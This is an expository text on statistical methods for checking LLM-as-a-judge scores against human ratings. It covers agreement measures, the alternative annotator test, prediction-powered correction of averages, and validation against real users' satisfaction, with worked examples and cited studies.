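A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all verdicts are the same. If both raters choose A 95% of the time, 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.05, so it's best to report both percent agreement and kappa.

With scores from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Rank correlation, which measures whether two raters put the answers in the same order, is more suitable. When there are no ties, Spearman's version is

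ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. If people rank five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point too high still gets a perfect 1, so rank correlation can't show whether a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from a person.

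These figures also need a human benchmark, because people disagree with one another, and the benchmark is easy to get wrong. Suppose three people and a judge each identify the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of the people will agree on 68% of pairs of answers, but the judge will agree with the majority of the three on 74%, because the majority is right more often than any one person. A developer who compared these two figures would conclude that the judge outperforms people, when it is only as accurate as each of them.

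### Agreement about systems and about single answers

A judge model can correctly identify the better of two systems but be useless for identifying the better of two answers to a single prompt. In a made-up example, people and a judge model compare systems A and B on 100 prompts.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| People prefer B | 24 | 16 | 40 |
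| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 60 of 100 prompts, and so does the judge. They then agree about which system is better and by how much. But they may agree on only 52 individual prompts, 36 where both prefer A and 16 where both prefer B. Chance would produce the same agreement, so kappa is 0. The judge might favor a style that A uses more often than B, in which case it would also favor a worse system that wrote in that style. The correlation of 0.98 between the length-corrected AlpacaEval ranking and Chatbot Arena's is evidence only of agreement about systems.

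*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a single correlation pooled across many prompts can overstate how well a judge distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores released with the data. The pooled correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. But differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. If a request is impossible to answer well, all four answers get low judge and reference scores, which raises the correlation without helping anyone choose among the four. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

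The practical cost appears when a developer uses the judge to pick the best of several answers. Landesberg measures it as

Recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

If random picks average 0.74, the best answers average 0.90 and the judge's picks average 0.78, recovery is 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

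Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied two answers to the same prompt in about two thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs and asked which answer was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, comparing pairs did worse than scoring each answer separately in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a fixed computing budget.

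The choice of test answers also affects measured agreement. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing between the original four answers. A developer should therefore test a judge on answers as similar in quality as those it will have to choose between.

Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

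| Judge | Pooled correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation within prompts is lower for every judge, but a judge can clearly do much better than 21%. Landesberg doesn't say whether people or a model produced the reference scores. If a model related to GPT-5.2 produced them, GPT-5.2's lead would partly reflect similarities in how the two models score. The results are therefore better evidence that pooled correlations are misleading than that any of these judges agrees with people.

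### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to compare a judge model with individual people on equal terms. The method needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how closely the omitted annotator matches them. For categories, the measure is the share of the others who gave the same label. For scores, it is the typical distance from the others' scores.
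3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the omitted annotator does, and the share on which the annotator matches them at least as well as the judge. Items on which the two do equally well count toward both shares.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

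The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is than the human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose three people and a judge model rate 100 answers for clarity. The judge is closer than the first person to the other two people's ratings on 20 answers, the first person is closer on 22, and they tie on 58. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.78 and the person's is 0.80. The judge passes if its share is significantly above the person's share minus a chosen allowance. It passes with an allowance of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.60 (p ≈ 0.003), but not with an allowance of 0.1, which sets it at 0.70 (p ≈ 0.11). A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

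The allowance often determines whether a judge passes. Above 0.3, almost every model that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05 almost every model failed. Their rule of thumb also sets the largest allowance when the annotators are experts, although wrong scores often do the most harm in those cases. Developers should fix the allowance before seeing any results, and base it on the harm mistakes would do as well as the cost of annotators.

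Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench, where annotators choose between two conversations. GPT-4o didn't win against any of the three experts in the main test on MT-Bench, although it looks as good as an expert when agreement rates are compared. It matched the majority verdict 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. Most of the conversations had only two annotators, so each comparison in the main test usually relied on one remaining person. The failure may partly reflect noisy data, and it doesn't prove that GPT-4o was a poor judge.

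Results also varied by aspect, which a single pass or fail for a whole dataset would hide. One dataset contains ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. All six judge models passed for sensitivity, only one or two passed for each of five other aspects, and none passed for the remaining four, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

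A pass can also be misleading when most answers get the same score. On SummEval's consistency aspect, 89% of the scores people gave news summaries were 5s. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave 5s about as often. It passed, and its share was 0.87, compared with around 0.45 for the other models. Yet across SummEval, the correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.12. Just-eval's clarity scores would carry the same risk because most are close to 5. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare scores.

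### Answers with more than one defensible rating

Disagreement about a score isn't always an error. If a user asks for a summary of a long report, a two-page answer is helpful to someone preparing for a meeting about the report but unhelpful to someone deciding whether to read it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases like this, in which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating.

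Most studies make raters choose a single option, so people and a judge model may choose differently even when they would accept the same options. Suppose both would accept either "helpful" or "unhelpful" as a rating for a two-page summary. If the people choose "helpful" and the judge chooses "unhelpful", they appear to disagree. A different judge that would accept only "helpful" would appear to agree with people better. Studies can instead let raters mark every option they consider reasonable, and Guerdan and colleagues call the marked options a response set.

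In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the standard approach sometimes selected the wrong judge. In the worst case, the judge it selected performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

In an earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the judge with the highest raw agreement with people was not necessarily the best one to use. Five judges rated online comments for toxicity. In the human data, "not toxic" and "hard to say" were a single option, so some people who chose it might also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions about how many would have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest raw agreement under every assumption. If no more than 20% would also have accepted "toxic", it was also the best judge for deciding which comments to block. If 30%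 would have, it matched people's decisions on only 55% of comments, while Mistral Small matched them on 84%. Nobody asked the raters whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so it isn't clear which judge a developer should have chosen.

Fairly inexpensive changes to how ratings are collected can help. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. Giving raters a "maybe" option for items that could go either way made one rating per item as useful as three without it. For helpfulness, a developer could add "depends on the user" and ask raters what it depends on. If raters can mark several options and a judge counts as right whenever its rating is among them, a rater who marks every option can never disagree with the judge. Developers who use these response sets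 should report how often raters marked more than one option.

### Agreement by aspect and field

Judge models' agreement with people on everyday questions may not carry over to specialist ones. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo to 25 questions in its own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert in the field. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts.

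| Question | Plain prompt, dietetics | Plain prompt, mental health | Expert prompt, dietetics | Expert prompt, mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 60% | 68% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Educational value | 55% | 60% | 45% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% | 80% | 73% |

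The experts agreed with one another about the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, and the judge agreed with them less often than that in both fields. But the study is small. The four-point gain from the expert instruction is one question out of 25, and a figure of 68% from 25 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points. The figure for each aspect comes from roughly ten questions, so even the drop from 70% to 40% for clarity may be a difference of only three verdicts. The judge model is also several generations old.

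The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 often rated an answer as clearer because it was more detailed or comprehensive. The experts wanted short, simple and well-organised answers, and one psychologist praised a response for not overwhelming a reader who might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 and the experts disagreed about what clarity means, so a more accurate judge with GPT-4's definition would still disagree with the experts. The experts also objected to harmful or outdated advice that GPT-4 did not mention, such as telling someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms.

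More recent work shows that a judge model's repeatability is a poor guide to its agreement with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
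| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so disagreement among people can't explain the judges' low correlations. That figure is surprisingly high, since the average correlation between people ranged from 0.41 to 0.77 in the four datasets with numerical ratings that Calderon and colleagues used. The answers came from GPT-2, a tiny and very old model, so the good ones may have been easy to tell from the bad, which would make the judges' results look even worse. Larger judge models would probably do better.

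### Retesting URIAL on MT-Bench

When human ratings are too expensive to collect for every claim, a developer can at least check whether a conclusion holds on a different measure. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) used MT-Bench to do this for URIAL, the prompt with three example answers that scored well on just-eval. In MT-Bench, the user asks a question and then a follow-up, and a GPT-4 judge scores each reply from 1 to 10.

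| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned model | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
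| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first replies, the tuned model scored higher in seven of the nine pairs. The exceptions were Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the same two base models that had scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions on just-eval in the original study. Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored lower than its tuned version on both measures, so MT-Bench reproduced the original ordering for all three base models in that study. The results did not support the broader conclusion that tuning matters less when the base model is good, because URIAL scored well below tuning with Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, which are better base models than any in the original study.

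On second replies, the tuned model won all nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. Just-eval couldn't have revealed this because it contains only single questions. Zhao and colleagues suspected the cause was that none of URIAL's examples included a follow-up question. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, but raised Mistral-7B v0.2's only from 5.55 to 5.68, so the lack of follow-up questions is at most part of the explanation.

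The retest also showed that the original comparison had overlooked the settings of URIAL's software, which always picks the most likely next token and penalises repetition. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on first replies, against 6.99 with URIAL's examples. Much of the apparent effect of the examples may therefore have come from the settings.

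MT-Bench is only a partly independent check on the just-eval results, because GPT-4 judged both tests and 80 of just-eval's instructions come from MT-Bench. If GPT-4 scores URIAL's friendly, numbered style more highly, that could have raised URIAL's results on both. Ruling this out would require human comparisons of the same replies, particularly for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, where URIAL led by only about 0.2 points on first replies.

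## Weighting and correcting scores with human ratings

A developer can use human ratings to decide how much each aspect should count and to correct an average score that is too high or too low, as well as to check whether a judge model agrees with people.

Just-eval's plain average gives every aspect the same weight for every request. This is a claim about what users value, because it makes a point of clarity worth as much as a point of factuality whether someone wants a bedtime story or the safe dose of a medicine. A weighted average makes the claim explicit:

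Overall score = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × clarity + w₃ × factuality + w₄ × depth + w₅ × engagement

The weights add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives two answers the scores below. In the last column, factuality counts for 40% and each other aspect for 15%.

| | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Equal weights | More weight on factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
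| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

Answer A scores higher with equal weights, and answer B scores higher when factuality counts for more. Most people would want the second set of weights for a question about medicine. For a bedtime story, they would probably want factuality to count for less than it does in either set, since it hardly matters there.

Equal weights also don't give the aspects equal influence. In the 2023 results, the stronger systems' clarity scores differed by at most 0.2 points, so clarity could change a five-aspect average by at most 0.04. Engagement, with the same weight, could change it by almost twice as much. Where a false answer could hurt someone, requiring a minimum factuality score may be safer than giving factuality a large weight, because high scores on other aspects could still offset a low factuality score in a weighted average.

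### Learning the weights from people's ratings

A developer can estimate the weights instead of choosing them. People give each of a few hundred answers an overall rating, the judge scores the same answers on each aspect, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the human ratings. Feuer and colleagues used a regression of the same form to predict the judge's verdicts instead of human ratings.

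The developer fits the regression on some prompts and tests it on the rest, keeping all answers to the same prompt together. The learned weights are worth using only if they predict ratings on the test prompts better than the plain average.

The coefficients are harder to interpret than the predictions. When two aspects correlate at 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Helpfulness might get a weight of 0.6 and factuality 0.1 in one sample, then 0.2 and 0.5 in another, with nearly identical predictions. A developer who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that users barely care about factuality.

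A coefficient also depends on how well the judge measures the aspect. If people care a lot about engagement but the judge's engagement scores are mostly noise, the regression will give engagement a small weight.

### LLM-Rubric and a panel of ten judges

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) used several aspect scores to predict how satisfied individual people would be with conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answered nine questions about each conversation, each in a separate prompt. Eight covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4.

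A small neural network then used GPT-3.5's answers to predict a particular rater's score. All raters shared some of its weights, and others were specific to each rater, so it could learn that one person rarely gives a 4 or that another dislikes long replies. The researchers trained it on 741 ratings by 24 professional annotators, who had read conversations with simulated users. They tested it on 223 real conversations that 13 of the same annotators had with the assistant and then rated.

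| Prediction of the rating | Typical error | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same score for every conversation | 0.82 | None |
| GPT-3.5's satisfaction score alone | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same score, adjusted to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric, with all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| LLM-Rubric, also given the rater's own answers to the eight questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Asking about specific qualities clearly helped, but it is hard to say how much. Hashemi and colleagues infer from the halved error that the system explains about three quarters of the variance in ratings, but a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to only about 12%. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.82, no prediction with that correlation could have a typical error below 0.77, so the two figures may describe different things, such as differences between raters and differences between one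 rater's conversations. The correlation suggests that the system still predicted poorly which conversations satisfied people.

The correlation doubled when the network used the raters' own answers to the eight questions (last row of the table), so it could combine aspects reasonably well, and the main problem was GPT-3.5's scoring of them. GPT-3.5's redundancy scores, for example, had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's. Leaving that question out made almost no difference to the predictions, but users may still mind redundancy.

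Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) later combined ten judges, each told to score one quality, in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They used 2,000 answers and measured R², the share of variance in overall ratings that each method explained.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Plain mean, rescaled by regression | 0.544 |
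| Learned combination, additive model | 0.575 |
| Learned combination, neural network | 0.578 |

More than half of the improvement over the plain mean came from rescaling it to match the ratings. Giving the judges different weights added only about 0.03. A language model, not people, produced the ratings by playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The study therefore shows that a learned combination of judge scores can recover a model's simulated preferences, which may be more regular than real ones.

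Sprejer and colleagues found that truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency contributed most, and harmlessness and explanatory depth least. But they measured importance as one minus the p-value, which reflects how strong the evidence is that a judge has any effect, not how large the effect is. Their ranking is therefore unsuitable as a set of weights.

### Correcting an average with a small labelled sample

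Sometimes a developer only wants to know the average score that people would give a model's answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a small number of real measurements with a large number of machine predictions. Applied to a judge model, it uses the human-rated answers to estimate how far the judge is off, and adjusts the average accordingly:

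Corrected mean = judge's mean on unlabelled answers + (human mean − judge's mean on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge's mean for helpfulness is 4.30 on 2,000 answers that no human has rated. On another 200 answers, the judge's mean is 4.25 and the human mean is 3.85. The judge's mean is 0.40 too high on these 200 answers, so the corrected mean for the 2,000 is 4.30 − 0.40 = 3.90.

The standard error has a part for each sample. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and its errors, meaning the differences between its scores and people's, have one of 0.9, then

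Standard error = √(0.6² / 2,000 + 0.9² / 200) = √(0.00018 + 0.00405) ≈ 0.065

The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.77 to 4.03. The uncorrected judge scores would give a much narrower interval, 4.27 to 4.33, but one far from the human average. Scoring more answers would narrow that interval further without removing the bias.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions from the judge make the corrected estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for yes/no scores, whatever the sizes of the two samples.

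The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers the developer wants to know about. If raters choose the short ones because they are quicker to read, the correction will reflect the judge's errors on short answers. As when measuring agreement, the developer must also tune the judge's prompt on different answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) applies this rule even to informal adjustments and recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared.

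Judge scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human ratings. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a standard test should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. With yes/no scores, tests on a biased judge's raw scores could be wrong about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This happens because when a judge has little random error, even a small, consistent bias looks statistically significant.

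The correction applies to the average, not to single answers. Subtracting 0.40 from every score would leave the answers in the same order, including any the judge ranked wrongly.

### How much labelling a judge saves

In the example, if the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 200 ratings alone would give a standard error of 1.0 / √200 = 0.071. Adding 2,000 judge scores reduces this only to 0.065. With a slightly worse judge, whose errors had a standard deviation of 1.1, the combined standard error would be 0.079, and the developer would do better to use the human ratings alone.

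Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight, λ, in both parts of the calculation. The method estimates λ from the data and sets it close to zero when the scores are uninformative, so the corrected estimate is essentially never worse than one from the human ratings alone, at least in reasonably large samples. In the example, the best weight is about 0.69, which gives a mean of 3.88 and a standard error of 0.064.

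Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

Effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

Here n is the number of labelled answers, N is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. The standard deviations in the example imply a correlation of 0.46, so ρ² is about 0.21 and the 200 labels give the same precision as about 247 labels would without the judge's scores. The table shows the equivalent number of labels for other correlations, again with 200 labelled answers out of 2,200.

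| Correlation with human ratings | ρ² | Effective labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 218 |
| 0.46 | 0.21 | 247 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 314 |
| 0.77 | 0.60 | 440 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 759 |

A weak judge therefore saves little labelling, and having it score more answers barely helps. Even with an unlimited number of scored answers, the 200 labels in the example would be equivalent to only 253 labels. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. The judge in the example is only just above that minimum, and the two small judges in Tiwari's study would both fall short.

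Combining judge scores with human ratings saves the fewest human labels when developers test their newest models, which is when they most want the savings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt studied yes/no scores, such as whether an answer is correct, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

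Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate does not guarantee accurate scores. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still overestimate or underestimate a model's success rate by up to 10 percentage points. If it overrates one model and underrates another, it could rank them in the wrong order even when their true success rates are almost 20 points apart.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

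The method above shifts the judge's average by a single amount, but a judge may be accurate about poor answers and too generous to good ones. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, first use the labelled answers to estimate the human rating that corresponds to each judge score. If people give an average of 3.4 to answers that the judge scores 4, a 4 becomes a 3.4. The conversion can also take an answer's length into account. They apply the conversion to all the answers, then add the average error that remains on the labelled ones.

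They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system set up to give unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores in place of people, at about 16 times the cost of GPT-4.1 nano.

The 95% confidence intervals from the judge's raw scores never contained the true average. After the correction, about 95% of the intervals contained it when they also allowed for uncertainty in the conversion. The ranking of the systems improved much less, from 90.9% of pairs in the right order with raw scores to 94.4% with corrected scores that accounted for length. Many of these comparisons were easy, because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system, which was far worse than the others.

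The method ordered 99% of pairs correctly with reference scores for 5% of the prompts, or about 250, at about a fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with GPT-5. The saving might differ with human ratings. People cost more than GPT-5, which would increase the saving, but they also disagree more, and their scores may be less similar to another model's than GPT-5's are, so the developer would probably need more labels.

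### Raters who want different things

A single set of weights describes an average user. If half of a product's users want detail and the other half want brevity, a regression on all their ratings may give depth a weight near zero, which would suit neither group. In LLM-Rubric, removing the rater-specific weights reduced the correlation with satisfaction from 0.35 to 0.20. Part of that drop may be because some raters are stricter than others, not because they value different qualities.

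He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, fitted judges to individuals by showing a model examples of one person's earlier choices. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 choices between pairs of answers. The annotators judged either helpfulness or harmlessness and could also answer "neutral". For each person and task, the researchers drew the examples from 40 choices and tested the judge on 60. Each prompt contained one to eight examples.

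The best set-ups predicted a person's choices up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than the same model without examples. Adding explanations that the annotators had recorded while watching a replay of their work improved accuracy the most. Records of what they clicked on and for how long were cheaper to collect but often made predictions worse. How hard people were to predict depended partly on how often they answered "neutral" and how far their answers differed from the consensus.

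Fitting a judge to people's choices can also work better than pooling several judges. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The researchers took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with or without a "sponsored" label. People made 18,576 judgments comparing the versions on six questions, including which was more natural, which was more helpful and which they preferred overall.

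Judges predicted whether a person would choose one version, the other or a tie, so random guessing is right a third of the time. The eight untrained judges included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judge | Correct, labelled advertisements | Correct, unlabelled advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight untrained judges | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
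| Qwen3-8B, after training on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

A majority vote of the eight judges was also significantly less accurate than the trained Qwen model, which is far smaller. Voting can cancel errors that differ between judges, but these judges tended to share a preference for placing the advertisement after the answer. All eight preferred this placement when the advertisement was labelled, and seven did when it was unlabelled, whereas people preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer.

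The trained model was trained on choices about the same kind of advertisement placement, so its lead doesn't show that it would judge anything else better. Its absolute accuracy is also hard to assess, because the dataset has only one human judgment for each question about each pair, and another person might often have answered differently.

### When the correction stops working

Weights and corrections can only be as good as the ratings behind them. If raters reward flattery, the learned weights will favor it too, and the corrected average will be a more precise estimate of ratings that flattery has inflated.

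A correction can also fail when the model changes, even if the prompts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan learned their conversion from the original Llama system's answers and checked it on the other four systems. It worked for three of them but overrated the unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with 2,200 answers, the correction was −0.40. If a new model wrote longer answers and the judge overrated them by 0.70, reusing the old correction would leave the average 0.30 too high.

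A change of users can have the same effect, because beginners and experts may rate the same answers differently. An update to the judge model can too, because it may change the scores even if the prompt stays the same. Hashemi and colleagues add that a correction may fail once developers design answers to score well on it, since those answers may exploit the judge's remaining mistakes.

Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking the correction on 50 to 200 newly labelled answers for each new model or period. The check is simple:

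Average remaining error = mean human rating − mean corrected score

If the mean error of the corrected scores differs clearly from zero, the developer should fit a new correction or rely on the human ratings alone. However, a small check can miss a real change. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about ±0.25 points with 50 labels and about ±0.12 with 200. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two models would take more than 200 labels.

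The average can also hide errors that cancel out. If the corrected scores are 0.5 too high for beginners and 0.5 too low for experts, and the sample contains equal numbers of each, the average error will be zero. Detecting these errors requires enough labels from each group to check the groups separately.

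## Comparing scores with users' own satisfaction and results

Most of the human ratings described so far came from people who hadn't asked the question and didn't know the asker's situation. If a homeowner asks why a boiler keeps losing pressure, an outside rater may find a tidy list of six possible causes very helpful. But the homeowner may have already ruled out four of them, may mainly want to know whether the boiler will last until the weekend, and will soon find out whether the advice works. Outside raters and judge models can only guess at these things.

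Outsiders often disagree when they guess how satisfied a user would be. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed with one another on 47.4% of ratings (kappa 0.19). Two judge models agreed with the annotators more often, on 59.0% of ratings (kappa 0.34). This shows that the judges can imitate annotators fairly well, but the annotators were themselves guessing how satisfied users would be.

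### Testing scores on logged sessions

To find out whether aspect scores predict what happens to users, a developer needs data from the users themselves.

1. Draw a random sample of real sessions, with the users' consent. Have the judge score each aspect without seeing any user feedback.
2. Ask each user for a rating, and record how many don't reply, since people who volunteer feedback may be unusually pleased or annoyed.
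3. Record a result that depends on neither the judge nor the user's opinion, such as whether code passed its tests or a refund went through.
4. Fit one model that predicts the rating from the aspect scores and another that predicts the result. Include the type of task and the length of the answer, because easy questions may produce both high scores and happy users.
5. Test both models on new sessions from users whose data played no part in the fitting.

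For satisfaction, the model could be a logistic regression like the one that corrects for length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × helpfulness + b₂ × clarity + b₃ × engagement + b₄ × length + (effect of task type)

Here p is the probability that the user is satisfied. In the second model, it is the probability that the task succeeds.

Accuracy alone can hide a real but modest relationship between scores and satisfaction. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. Half of the users received answers that scored 5 for clarity, and 85% of them are satisfied, compared with 75% of the rest. The clarity score is related to satisfaction, but because most users in both groups are satisfied, using the score doesn't improve on the 80% accuracy of always guessing "satisfied".

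A measure called AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen satisfied user's answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen dissatisfied user's, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC in the example is 0.58, which is better than chance but far too low to predict what any one user will think.

### MyScholarQA and its 21 users

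*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) evaluated MyScholarQA, a system that writes personalized research reports, first with simulated users and then with real ones. MyScholarQA infers a researcher's profile from papers they select, proposes actions for each question, such as adding a section on metrics, and writes a report that follows the actions the researcher approves.

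In place of real users, the first evaluation used sets of computer science papers, each set sharing a first author, and paired them with questions from an existing benchmark. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 97.1% of the statements in the best model's profiles as accurate and chose personalised actions over generic ones in more than 90% of comparisons. MyScholarQA's reports scored highest on three of five measures when compared with five other systems, including products from OpenAI and Perplexity.

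The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists who already used tools of this kind. Each brought five papers and three questions, and spent 90 minutes reviewing the system's output while thinking aloud. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and resulting changes to reports. One of the researchers went through all 1,044 judgments and identified nine common problems in the other 27%.

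| Output | Problem | Frequency among disliked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something true of some papers to the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a common practice in the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "X, not Y" for someone who does Y | 12.2% |
| Action | Is too narrow | 43.8% |
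| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
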